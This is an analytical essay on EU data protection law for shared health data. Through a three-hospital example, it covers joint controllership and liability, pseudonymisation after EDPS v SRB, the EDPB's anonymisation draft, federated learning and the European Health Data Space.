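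The hospitals must make the essence of the arrangement available to patients, for example in the privacy notice. They can name a single contact point, but patients do not have to use it. If a patient of hospital C asks hospital A to erase her record from the pool, A must not send her to C. The EDPB recommends that A pass the request on to whichever hospital handles such requests. The arrangement does not bind data protection authorities either, so they can approach any of the three hospitals.

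A weaker party may find it hard to negotiate fair terms with a stronger one. According to the EDPB, this imbalance does not end joint control or excuse the weaker party from its GDPR obligations. A small hospital that cannot get an acceptable arrangement therefore has reason to stay out of the pool until it can.

### A claim for the whole damage

Under Article 82(4), any hospital that shares responsibility for damage may have to compensate the patient in full. Article 82(5) then lets it recover the others' shares of the compensation, based on their responsibility for the damage.

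If an intruder copied the pool and a court awarded each of the 20,000 patients €100, the total would be €2 million. All the patients could claim from hospital C, although its own 3,000 patients account for only €300,000 of that. If they did, the hospital would pay the full €2 million and then try to recover the rest from A and B.

How much it can recover depends on how responsibility is divided. The table compares a split by number of records with one a court might choose if hospital A had ignored warnings about the server.

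| Hospital | By number of records (60%, 25%, 15%) | A mainly at fault (80%, 10%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | €1,200,000 | €1,600,000 |
| B | €500,000 | €200,000 |
| C | €300,000 | €200,000 |

The second division fits Article 82(5) better, since it refers to responsibility for the damage and not to the amount of data each party contributed. Under that division, C should get back €1.8 million. If hospital A cannot pay, C recovers only B's €200,000 and bears the remaining €1.8 million, six times its own patients' claims, unless national law makes B share the loss.

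If Hospital C had agreed to the security measures in the arrangement but never asked whether anyone applied them, it could hardly escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. The arrangement can require Hospital A to compensate C or take out insurance, but no agreement between the hospitals can reduce what a patient may claim.

### Research consortia in the draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026 on research apply the same test to consortia. Organisations that write a research protocol together may all be joint controllers, even if only some of them handle data and their contributions are unequal. Funding the research or advising on the protocol does not by itself make an organisation a joint controller. The partners must document how they divide responsibility, including any differences in their levels of responsibility.

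In the EDPB's main example, a pharmaceutical company, several university hospitals and a private research institute study a treatment for lymphoma. They draft and approve one protocol. The hospitals collect the patients' data, and a common interface gives the partners access to separate databases without moving the records. A steering committee runs the system, with an equal say for every partner.

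All the partners, including those that treat no patients, are joint controllers for the study and the common database. Each hospital remains the sole controller for its patients' care. When smaller groups of partners later investigate separate questions, only the members of each group are joint controllers for its work. The pharmaceutical company then starts its own project to develop a drug for the treatment's side effects, and it is the sole controller for that project. The IT suppliers are processors throughout.

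Not every shared research database leads to joint control. In another example, hospitals make pseudonymised health data available to a public university, which decides what to collect and keep and on what conditions researchers may use the data. The university is an independent controller for the database, and a pharmaceutical company that retrieves data for its own research is an independent controller for that research. Hospitals A, B and C could do the same by letting a university run the pool on its own terms. They would then have less say over the model, and each would still need a lawful reason to hand over its records.

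### Does wide joint control deter cooperation?

The public consultation on the draft ran from 16 April to 25 June 2026 (FIZ Karlsruhe, 2026). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 80 companies, made one of the most direct criticisms of the rules on consortia. In its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026), CIPL argues that the draft makes organisations responsible for decisions they do not really control. It fears this will discourage research partnerships and asks the EDPB not to treat joint control as the default. It also objects to treating a party as a controller when it holds only pseudonymised data and cannot identify anyone, since such a party cannot answer a patient's request.

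The EDPB's draft guidelines do not extend joint control as far as CIPL suggests. They treat the university database as an example of separate control, and they exclude funders and consultants who contribute only money or advice. CIPL also criticises the EDPB for treating parties that process no data as controllers, but the Court took that position in 2018, and the EDPB cannot overrule the Court in guidelines. A party that cannot identify patients can agree in the arrangement that the hospital holding their names will respond to them, but that party can still face claims for damages.

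CIPL relies on Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court in Fashion ID and warned that a very wide concept of joint control could dilute accountability. If everyone is responsible, each party may expect another to do the work. The Court followed part of his advice and limited joint control to the operations that the parties determine together. In the hospital pool, hospital A is therefore not responsible for how hospital B uses the finished model on its wards.

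The Court has also held that joint controllers do not have to share responsibility equally. IAB Europe, an association that the Court held to be a joint controller in 2024, commented in 2018 that the fan-page judgment might have "opened the floodgates" to very broad readings of "controller", but it saw unequal responsibility as a safeguard.

A joint controller with less responsibility can face a smaller fine, because an authority can take each party's conduct into account. The Lithuanian authority fined the health centre four times as much as the company that built the app. Unequal responsibility also matters when hospital C tries to recover money from A. It does not help C when a patient sues, since Article 82(4) makes each controller liable for the entire damage. Soon after the fan-page judgment, the law firm Bird & Bird's *What is next after the ECJ ruling on joint control* argued that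 the Court must have meant something other than joint control under Articles 26 and 82. That is harder to argue now that the Court has repeated in IAB Europe, a case under the GDPR, that joint controllers need not be equally responsible. The two rules are compatible if unequal responsibility governs how the controllers deal with each other and how authorities treat them, while each still owes the patient full compensation, as in the EDPB's draft.

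Small partners therefore have good reason to be cautious, as hospital C's €1.8 million shows. But the alternative would shift the risk to patients, who would have to find out which hospital had failed to protect the server before they could sue. The hospitals chose each other as partners and can check each other's security, while patients can do neither. This is a strong argument for the Court's approach, at least where the partners really decided together.

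There is little evidence that joint control itself prevents research. CIPL predicts a chilling effect but names no project that failed because of it. Other respondents complain more about inconsistent classification. ACRO (2026), which represents clinical research companies, writes that regulators, ethics committees and data protection authorities across the EU classify the organisers and sites of clinical trials inconsistently, causing delays and compliance risks. Liu and Lejeune (2026), of the non-profit cancer research organisation EORTC, report in *EORTC contribution to the public consultation concerning EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* that contract negotiations are long because some countries or hospitals insist on a particular role. They ask for examples of how joint controllers should divide their tasks.

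Some responses suggest that joint control is not the main obstacle. MRCT Center (2026), which works on clinical trials, supports the draft's approach to roles in research. HRDPN, a network concerned with data protection in health research, writes that differences between national laws often determine whether a cross-border project can go ahead. If hospital B were in another member state, the three hospitals could agree on their roles and still be unable to pool their data because one country's research law did not allow it.

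Legislation could remove some of the uncertainty by naming the controller. The European Commission's proposed European Biotech Act would do this for certain processing by sponsors of medicine trials, the organisations responsible for running them. The proposal would not settle the roles of hospitals A, B and C, because their project trains a model on existing records and tests no medicine.

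## When the same records are personal data for one party and not for another

The GDPR applies only to personal data. Suppose hospital C replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that connects codes to names, and gives the coded records to the software company. The hospital can still identify any patient. If the company cannot, the records may fall outside the GDPR for the company, which would then need no legal basis, no exception for health data and no notice to patients. The Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that the same records can be personal data for one party and not for another.

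### The identifiability test

Under Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller "or another person" could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. The recital also treats coded data as information on an identifiable person if somebody could use additional information to link the data to that person.

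Lawyers have read this in two ways. On the absolute reading, coded records are personal data for everyone as long as anybody has the list of codes. On the relative reading, they are personal data only for a holder who could realistically identify the people in them. The words "another person" seem to favour the absolute reading, but it is hard to say whether a means is "reasonably likely" to be used without asking who would use it.

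According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that one can treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the draft's examples, websites send an advertising firm a pseudonym calculated from the features of each visitor's device. The visitor is identifiable to the firm because it can follow them across sites and choose which adverts to show them, even though it never learns who they are.

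Data can be non-personal for a party even if some risk of identification remains. The Court of Justice had already held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits the identification or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The Court has also considered information that a body doesn't hold itself. In *Breyer* (2016), data were personal for a controller that had legal means of obtaining the missing information from someone else. In a 2024 case about a press release that did not name its subject, the Court asked whether readers could identify the person with the help of the internet.

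### EDPS v SRB

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, a procedure in which shareholders and creditors lost their investments. To decide whether to compensate them, the SRB asked the consultancy Deloitte whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) describes how the SRB collected the shareholders' and creditors' views on its preliminary decision. They first registered with proof of their identity and investment, and those who qualified received a personal link to a form with seven questions.

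The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, and each comment got a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see the registration data. After the SRB removed duplicates and irrelevant comments, 3,730 remained, of which 1,104 concerned Deloitte's valuation. In June 2019 the SRB gave a few Deloitte employees access to those 1,104 comments on a secure server. If several people had sent the same comment, Deloitte saw it once and did not know how many had sent it. Only the SRB could trace a code to an author, and it kept the codes so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment.

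Participants complained to the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS reprimanded the SRB in June 2020. After a review, it replaced that decision in November, finding that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. It imposed no corrective measure because of the SRB's safeguards.

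The SRB challenged the November decision, and in April 2023 the General Court annulled it for two reasons. The EDPS had concluded that the comments "related to" their authors without examining the comments' content, purpose and effect. It had also assessed identifiability from the SRB's perspective, when it should have asked whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

On appeal, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 and made three findings:

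- An opinion expresses its author's thinking, so it necessarily relates to the author. The EDPS did not have to examine its purpose or effect as well.
- Coded data are not personal data for every person in all cases. Pseudonymisation can prevent everyone except the controller from identifying people, and for those others the data may then not be personal.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the controller collects them. Identifiability is therefore a question of what the controller could do at that moment, and Deloitte's abilities were irrelevant.

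The EDPS had argued, with the EDPB's support, that coded data are always personal because the information needed to decode them exists. The Court answered that the test of which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used would then have no practical effect. It added that the law cannot require a body to do things such as inform people it has no way of identifying. On the duty to inform, it reasoned that people need to know the possible recipients before they decide whether to hand over their data. The SRB had therefore breached that duty even if Deloitte could not have identified any author.

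Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls the judgment a Pyrrhic victory for the EDPS, which won the appeal although the Court rejected its argument about coded data. The Court did not decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. It said they might not be, provided that Deloitte could not undo the SRB's safeguards or identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. *When data relate to us*, a reading of the judgment by the digital rights group EDRi, points out that the data set was unusual because the SRB had aggregated the comments as well as coding them. A comment on the valuation of a bank also contains much less information about its author than a hospital record does about a patient.

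The Court was applying Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions, but it held that the definitions in the two regulations are essentially identical and must be interpreted the same way. It sent the SRB's remaining plea back to the General Court. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the parties then withdrew the case and that the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025. The EDPS's office told LaCasse that the Court of Justice's judgment remains binding.

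#### Passing the records on

The EDPB had warned the Court that a controller could use the relative reading to take data outside the law by coding them and giving them to an outsider, who could then publish them freely. The Court replied that whether the data are personal must be assessed again each time a recipient passes them on. If one cannot rule out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal both for that transfer and for the next recipient's processing. In a 2023 case about vehicle data, the Court had held that data can also become personal, indirectly, for the party that makes them available.

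Chiara notes that this rule could apply to a recipient that doesn't know the next party can identify anyone. A careful recipient will therefore restrict access even to data that are not personal in its own hands. This addresses much of the EDPB's concern, though it depends on authorities finding out about transfers between companies that regard themselves as outside the GDPR.

### The EDPB's draft on anonymisation

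The EDPB adopted its draft on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 to update its predecessor's 2014 opinion. The EDPB now accepts that information can be anonymous for some bodies and personal for others, and first asks for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous.

#### Whose view counts

When an organisation decides for itself why and how to use data, whether the data are personal for it depends on its own ability to identify people. The EDPB gives an example close to hospital C's plan, in which a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent institute for research. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, the institute takes no instructions, and the data never return to the hospital. Whether the institute holds personal data therefore depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

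Whether records are personal data for a processor depends on whether they are personal data for the controller. If a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis on its behalf, and the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The EDPB reasons that the processor role exists to stop controllers from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

Chiara had raised the opposite possibility, that a processor with coded records might not have to comply with Article 28 because it holds no personal data. Chiara also made the counter-argument that a processor acts on the controller's behalf and the relative reading should help only recipients that are controllers in their own right. The EDPB has adopted the second view, so its draft offers processors very little. The Court did not settle the point, because the EDPS had raised Deloitte's possible role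 as a processor only on appeal.

#### What people could do with the data

The next step after choosing the perspective is to ask who might help to identify a person and how. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among the possible actors, though not all of them matter in every case. An organisation has the means to identify people if it lacks the skill itself but could easily hire someone who has it.

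The EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law, so a statutory ban can make identification unlikely. Evidence of a concrete risk can rebut this assumption, for instance if nobody enforces the ban or others have broken it in comparable situations. A contractual ban carries less weight because the parties can change or ignore it, and it should only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people, which is hard to prove and may change.

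It offers two ways to do the assessment. In the *contextual approach*, the controller examines what each relevant party could do. This follows the legal standard, but the controller may miss something a recipient has and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. In the *simplified approach*, the controller ignores the differences between parties and asks whether anyone with the right information could identify people. It may then treat data as personal when the law does not require this. A failure under the simplified approach does not prove that the controller has broken the GDPR.

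Both approaches use the same three criteria. "No Record Isolation" means that no combination of values in the data belongs to just one person. "No Linkage" concerns whether someone could connect a record with other data about the same person. "No Inference" means that nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion about a specific person from the data. A conclusion is meaningful if it depends on the data and could affect that person's rights or interests. General patterns do not count. For example, if a bank learns from old loan data that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant, the old data may still be anonymous.

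Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis, and health records nearly always fail the first.

### How three harmless facts find a patient

The invented excerpt below contains six of hospital C's records after the hospital has replaced the names with codes.

| Code | Age | Postcode | Diagnosis | Back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 34 | 4410 | Asthma | No |
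| M2 | 34 | 4410 | Appendicitis | No |
| R9 | 71 | 4410 | Heart failure | Yes |
| T4 | 71 | 4413 | Heart failure | No |
| W1 | 76 | 4413 | Heart failure | Yes |
| Z8 | 58 | 4417 | Huntington's disease | Yes |

Two patients are 71 and three live in postcode 4410, but only R9 fits both. A neighbour who knows the man's age and that his record is in the file can find his row and learn that he has heart failure and had to go back to hospital. K7 and M2 share an age and a postcode, so a neighbour would also need to know which of them has asthma to tell them apart. No two rows share the same age, postcode and diagnosis.

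A larger file helps less than one might expect. If hospital C's 3,000 patients were spread at random over 80 ages and 30 postcodes, or 2,400 combinations, about 860 of them would have a combination no one else shared. Adding 50 diagnosis groups would raise that to about 2,900. Real patients cluster, so the true numbers would be lower, but unusual patients would still stand out, and the readmission model uses 20 facts per patient rather than three.

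The hospital could replace exact ages with 30-year bands and shorten the postcodes to "44". K7, M2 and Z8 would then share an age band and a postcode, as would R9, T4 and W1. But the three older patients all have heart failure, so the neighbour would still learn the 71-year-old's diagnosis without knowing which row is his. The EDPB makes the same point about a table of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and abbreviated postcode. Someone who knows those details about a person, and knows that the person is in the table, may be able to infer the diagnosis.

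The neighbour matters only if he could get the file. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds such a table, has deleted the original data and protects the table well. Its staff never treated the patients and have no list of who is included. The institute accepts that the file could leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that the leaked file would reach a patient's friends or family. It concludes that no relevant party would know that a particular person's data are in the table. The EDPB stresses that this conclusion depends on the circumstances and needs careful reasoning.

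### The dispute over the definition

The European Commission tried to write the relative reading into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. Under the wording Chiara quotes, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. The information would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

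In February 2026 the two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, urged legislators to reject the new definition. They argue in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a press release on their joint opinion, that it goes beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also object to Article 41a, because it would in effect let the Commission decide where data protection law applies. According to the IAPP, they also thought the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

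The sentence about later recipients most strongly supports their objection. Suppose the software company holds coded records that it cannot decode, and wants to sell them to an insurer that could match them with its own customers. Under the Court's case law, that sale involves personal data. Under the Commission's wording, the company could argue that the insurer's ability to match the records does not make them personal data while the company holds them. The Commission could reply that it meant to protect only holders who never pass the data on, but the proposed text did not say so clearly.

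According to the presidency of the Council of the EU, a majority of member states also opposed the change and favoured deleting both the new definition and Article 41a. The presidency proposed replacing them with an Article 29a on pseudonymisation, and in June 2026 it added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others (Council of the EU, 2026). White reports that the October negotiating position keeps the present definition.

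In the June text, the relative test survived only in Recital 27a, under which the controller or processor would consider its actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities. Truth on the Market welcomes the word "actual" because it discourages authorities from relying on purely hypothetical ways of identifying people, but would have preferred a binding provision. The lack of one probably matters little, because the Court's judgment binds authorities and national courts either way. If the Council prevails, organisations will have to work with that judgment and the EDPB's guidelines.

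### Hospital C's 3,000 records

If hospital C asks the company to train a model for its own wards, the company is the hospital's processor. The hospital can identify every patient, so in the EDPB's view the coded records are personal data for the company as well, and Article 28 applies in full. Coding the records still reduces the harm if they leak.

Chiara suggests that a processor might in theory reuse records it cannot decode, for instance to train algorithms, if the controller had told people about this. The company could argue that it sets the purpose of the reuse, so from then on its own perspective determines whether the records are personal data. But until then it holds personal data on the hospital's behalf, and taking them for its own product exceeds the hospital's instructions, so it would still need the hospital's permission.

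If the company instead receives the records to develop its own product, it is independent, and whether the records are personal data is judged from its own perspective. It then has to show that it cannot identify the patients, and its hosting business makes this harder. Suppose 300 of hospital C's patients have also been treated at hospital A. The company stores hospital A's records, with names, ages, postcodes and diagnoses, and could use them to identify many of the 300. If it can identify even some of them, the EDPB would treat the whole file as containing personal data, unless the company handles the identifiable records separately.

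The company may use hospital A's records only on that hospital's instructions, so the matching would be unlawful, and one can normally assume that a company obeys the law. An authority might want more evidence, since processors sometimes ignore their instructions, as the marketing company Mobius did when it used Deezer's data. The company's case would be much stronger if it kept the coded file on a separate system, run by staff with no access to hospital A's records. The argument seems very unlikely to succeed for coded copies of hospital A's own records, since the company already stores the originals.

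What the company sends back to hospital C also matters. If it sends a list of codes for patients with a high risk of readmission, the hospital can look up those patients and call them. The company would then be giving information about individuals to someone who can identify them, so the transfer would involve personal data for both parties. If the company sends back a finished model instead, whether the model contains personal data needs a separate analysis.

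The company's position also depends on how well the list of codes is protected. In an example from the EDPB, a media company shares data that can be decoded only with its own files, but its network security is out of date and there have been several break-ins. The shared data are anonymous for the public authority that receives them, but not for criminals who could intercept them and then steal the files. If hospital C had the same weakness, it would have to fix the problem and test the data again. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically, because identification gets easier over time and AI agents are likely to make it cheaper.

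#### What stays with the hospital

The relative reading can free the company from its duties, but the records remain personal data for hospital C. The law firm Garrigues notes that a controller that can reverse the coding must comply fully with data protection law. The hospital must therefore still meet every requirement for giving records to another controller, including those on its legal basis and on health data.

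Preparing the records is also processing, so it needs a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that anonymisation shares the legal basis of the earlier processing if it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. This presumption helps a hospital that anonymises old files for its own statistics, but does not clearly cover one that prepares records for another organisation's product.

After EDPS v SRB, hospital C also cannot leave the company out of its privacy notice because the company sees only codes. Article 13 of the GDPR contains the same duty to name recipients, or categories of recipients, when collecting data. The EDPB says a controller should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified, and should keep records of how it anonymised and tested the data.

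The contract still matters for erasure. If a patient successfully asks hospital C to delete her record, the hospital can find her code and ask the company to delete the matching row. If the file is not personal data for the company, the GDPR does not require the company to comply, so the hospital should get a contractual promise to delete rows on request before it shares the file.

Coding therefore works best when a hospital with its own lawful reason to share sends records one way to an independent recipient that has no other data on the patients and will not pass the file on. A university with no ties to the region would fit better than the software company. If the three hospitals pool their records, coding does not exempt them from the rules on joint controllers, because a body that helps decide why and how to process personal data can be a joint controller without having access to the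 data.

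## Why data stays in separate organisations, and the laws that open a way across

Even if hospitals A, B and C met every GDPR condition for combining their records, incompatible databases or reluctance to help a rival could still keep the records apart. Engineers call data that stay inside one organisation, cut off from related data elsewhere, a "data island". The parties can often solve a problem caused by the GDPR's roles with a different contract or division of work, but a contract won't remove these other obstacles, so it matters how much of the isolation the roles cause.

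### Where the phrase comes from

The image of data as islands comes from the literature on federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving the records. Yang, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Federated Machine Learning* (2019) that data in most industries exist "in the form of isolated islands". Three months later, *Federated Forest* (2019), which introduced a method for organisations that hold different facts about the same people, used the shorter "data islands".

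Yang and colleagues, who worked at universities in Hong Kong and Beijing and at the Chinese company WeBank, blamed competition between firms, concerns about privacy and security, complicated administrative procedures and prohibitive cost for keeping data in separate organisations. They treated the GDPR, which had then applied for less than nine months, as a further obstacle. In the usual data trade they describe, one company collects data, a second cleans and merges them, and a third uses them to build models to sell. They argue that this breaks laws such as the GDPR because people may not know what anyone will later do with the models. That claim is too broad, because such a chain can be lawful if every controller in it has a legal basis, keeps to a compatible purpose and informs people, though each extra company makes this harder.

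They also write that even departments of the same company meet heavy resistance when they try to integrate their data. Under the GDPR those departments normally belong to one controller, so the company can combine their data without disclosing it to another controller or contracting with a processor. The company must still respect the purposes for which it collected the data, but the GDPR's controller and processor roles cannot explain the resistance.

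Truong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning*, give almost the same list of causes, but add the difficulty of moving large amounts of varied data and put more weight on data protection law. Their wording is so close to Yang's that their list is hardly independent evidence for his. Both papers assert the causes without measuring how much each contributes. Both also present federated learning as a remedy, which is a reason to stress the obstacles to moving records.

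### Which causes a change of role would remove

The table sorts the causes by origin. The last column is an inference from the GDPR's rules on each role.

| Cause | Origin | Would a different role remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A host may not merge its customers' records for its own model | GDPR roles | No. As a controller it would need the customers' permission and its own legal basis |
| A hospital needs a lawful ground to give records to another controller | GDPR roles | Yes, if the recipient works only for the hospital, as its processor |
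| Each partner in a pool may have to pay for the others' failures | GDPR roles | Partly. Separate controllers avoid this, but each hospital then needs a ground for disclosure |
| Medical secrecy | Other law | Rarely |
| National conditions on health data under Article 9(4) | Other law | Rarely |
| Competition law | Other law | No |
| Trade secrets and rivalry | Not legal | No |
| Incompatible formats | Not legal | No |
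| Cost | Not legal | Only the part spent on negotiating roles |

National law and professional codes separately oblige doctors to keep patients' information confidential, and in some countries a breach is a crime. A hospital can therefore have a sound GDPR basis for sharing data and still need the patient to release it from this duty, or a national provision that lifts it. National law may treat a contractor working for the hospital more leniently than an outside company, so the processor role can sometimes help. It helps less with national conditions under Article 9(4), which usually depend on the type of data and the purpose.

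Competition law is unlikely to block a medical model. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can count as such an agreement. Prices charged to insurers are that kind of information, but a readmission model can be trained without them.

Incompatible formats are a more ordinary problem. If hospital A counts a transfer from another hospital as a new admission and hospital B does not, a merged file would contain readmissions that never happened, and somebody would have to find and correct them. *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes harmonising data as fundamental, and as much more challenging when access to the data is restricted, so leaving the records in place makes this obstacle worse.

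### What firms did after the GDPR

The strongest large-scale measurement of the GDPR's effect on firms' data concerns storage. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), uses a large cloud provider's records to compare 16,281 firms in the EU and the UK with 16,409 in the United States between July 2015 and March 2020. Each firm used data centres on only one side of the Atlantic, so the GDPR covered the first group and very likely did not cover the second.

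They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the American group from the change in the European one, so anything that affected both alike, such as cheaper storage, cancels out. To make the groups comparable, they allowed for separate trends by industry and by firms' storage use before the GDPR.

European and American firms followed similar trends in the two years before the GDPR applied. European firms then stored about 12% less data than the American trend implied in the first year, and about 23% less in the second. The paper reports these gaps as 12.9% and 25.7% because it reads logarithmic regression coefficients directly as percentages. On the paper's scale, European firms' use of computing also fell by 15.4% relative to American firms. European firms may still have stored more each year, since the study measures only the gap between the two groups.

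Demirer and colleagues found similar results among firms that used no other cloud provider, and among start-ups, which seldom run their own servers. These checks matter because one provider's records could mislead if European firms had moved their data elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22% on average but total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data make up a small part of what firms spend.

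The study doesn't show what happened to model training. The provider's records measure the amount of data stored and computing hours used, but don't distinguish patient files from product photographs, or model training from payroll. The industry groups are too broad to isolate hospitals, and the main sample ends in March 2020, before the boom in generative AI. Most importantly, the study measures how much data each firm stores, not how much firms share. European firms may have had less data to train on, but the study cannot show that they found it harder to combine data with others.

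The evidence on cross-border health research consists mostly of reports from people who do it. Malpetti and colleagues write that data protection and AI laws make multicentre studies more challenging, but give no figures. The complaints from EORTC and HRDPN in the EDPB's consultation on research are also reports of this kind. Both groups know the work well, but their accounts cannot show how much time a different allocation of roles would save.

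### What separation costs a model

Let $V_C$ be the accuracy of a model that hospital C trains alone, and $V_{SUM}$ the accuracy of a model trained on all three hospitals' records in one place. Separation then costs hospital C $V_{SUM} - V_C$. The hospitals cannot measure this while their records stay apart. They can measure $V_{FED}$, the accuracy of a federated model, and Yang and colleagues define the loss from federated training as smaller than $\delta$ if

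$$|V_{FED} - V_{SUM}| < \delta.$$

If the performance of a federated model differs from that of a pooled model by less than $\delta$, then its measured gain over a single-site model, $V_{FED} - V_C$, is within $\delta$ of the performance lost by keeping the data separate. When $\delta$ is small, comparing federated and single-site models is therefore a reasonable way to estimate that loss. Malpetti and colleagues report that early studies on electronic health records found no practical loss from federated training compared with pooling.

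The review also lists gains over "single-party analyses". In the table, "generalisability" means how well a model works on data from places that took no part in training it.

| Task | Year | Accuracy | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying breast density | 2020 | +6% | +46% |
| Predicting COVID-19 outcomes after 24 and 72 hours | 2021 | +16% | +38% |
| Outlining a rare brain tumour on scans | 2022 | +23% to 33% | +15% |
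| Predicting how drug molecules act, at ten pharmaceutical companies | 2023 | +12% | +12% |

The brain-tumour study, by Pati and colleagues, involved 71 sites. It compared its model with one trained on public scans, so its gains do not strictly measure the benefit of cooperation over a single hospital working alone. The percentages also come from different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the tasks. The review is from 2025, but the experiments are older and mostly cover images and molecules, whereas the readmission project uses tables of patient data.

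Spain's data protection authority (AEPD, 2025) says hospitals struggle to build large enough training sets both because health data have special legal protection and because each hospital sees few patients with a given disease. It describes a brain-tumour project in which no single location had enough data, because the disease varies so much and laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently.

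The three hospitals would gain unequally from cooperation. A simple model with 20 facts needs roughly 200 to 400 readmissions. Hospital A has about 1,200, B 500 and C 300, so only C might fall short. For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, A would have 12 cases, B five and C three. Hospital A would supply 60% of the records but, at least for common conditions, benefit the least from pooling them. If A also competes with the other two for patients, it may decline to take part even if its lawyers approve.

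### The European Health Data Space

Changing an organisation's role leaves most of these obstacles in place, so the EU has legislated for health data directly. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Chapter IV governs secondary use, which is the use of health data for purposes such as research, statistics and policy rather than the patient's own care. Under these rules, hospital A would have to supply records to a public body that decides who may use them.

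Any person or organisation may apply, including a company. Applicants from outside the EU qualify only if their country takes part in the system or gives EU applicants comparable access. The regulation expressly permits "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of health research that aims to benefit patients, professionals or administrators. It also permits using the data to improve the delivery of care, which fits the hospitals' readmission model. Users may not use the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as setting insurance premiums.

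The software company might have a stronger case under the EHDS than under the EDPB's draft guidelines, under which its product would probably not count as research. The EHDS lists "development and innovation activities for products or services" as a form of health research, so the company could argue that its tool is covered. But the activity must still be research and improve care or public health, and it is unclear how strictly the new bodies will read that condition.

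#### From application to training

Each member state designates a health data access body. Applicants describe the data they want, the purpose, the expected benefit, their safeguards and who will see the data. The access body checks the application against the regulation, including whether the applicant has the right expertise and a legal basis under Article 6(1) of the GDPR. It has three months to decide and can take three more. The hospital then has up to three months to deliver the records, or six if the body extends the deadline, and the body normally makes them available within another two. An applicant could wait eight months, or fourteen with both extensions.

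The body supplies anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise it supplies pseudonymised data, and only the body or a trusted third party holds the information needed to reverse the codes. Users work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that only people named in the permit may enter. The system logs what they do, and the body reviews their download requests so that only non-personal data leave. The software company could train its model in this environment, but it could take the weights out only if they contain no personal data. It would also have to publish its results, normally within 18 months of finishing.

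A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. Patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse that choice. But an opt-out does not affect permits already issued, so a patient who opts out after a project gets its permit could remain in its data for years. Member states may also let public health bodies, and others with public health tasks, use opted-out data for certain purposes.

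#### Roles written into the law

Article 74 of the EHDS assigns the parties' roles in advance, so nobody has to work out afterwards who decided what.

| Party | Activity | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder, such as hospital A | Making records available to the access body | Controller |
| Access body | Deciding on applications and preparing the records | Controller |
| Data user, such as the software company | Training in the secure environment | Controller |
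| Access body | Providing the secure environment to the user | Processor for the user |

The access body is therefore a controller when it prepares the file and a processor when it hosts the company's work on the file. Hospital C and the company are not joint controllers for the training. If the company misuses records inside the environment, the hospital should not normally have to compensate patients, whereas it might have to if it had pooled its records with hospitals A and B.

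A member state can also designate a hospital as a "trusted health data holder". The hospital then assesses applications and runs its own secure environment, but the access body still makes the decision. Hospital A could therefore provide the environment as the software company's processor, even though the company is A's processor for everyday hosting.

The company already stores hospital A's 12,000 records under its hosting contract, but a permit covers only the data in the secure environment. Training on the hosted copy would still exceed the hospital's instructions.

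#### Which obstacles the EHDS removes

The regulation largely removes the hospital's need for a legal basis, because it requires the hospital to supply the data. It can probably also serve as the specific EU law needed for the GDPR's research exception for health data. The company must still show its own legal basis.

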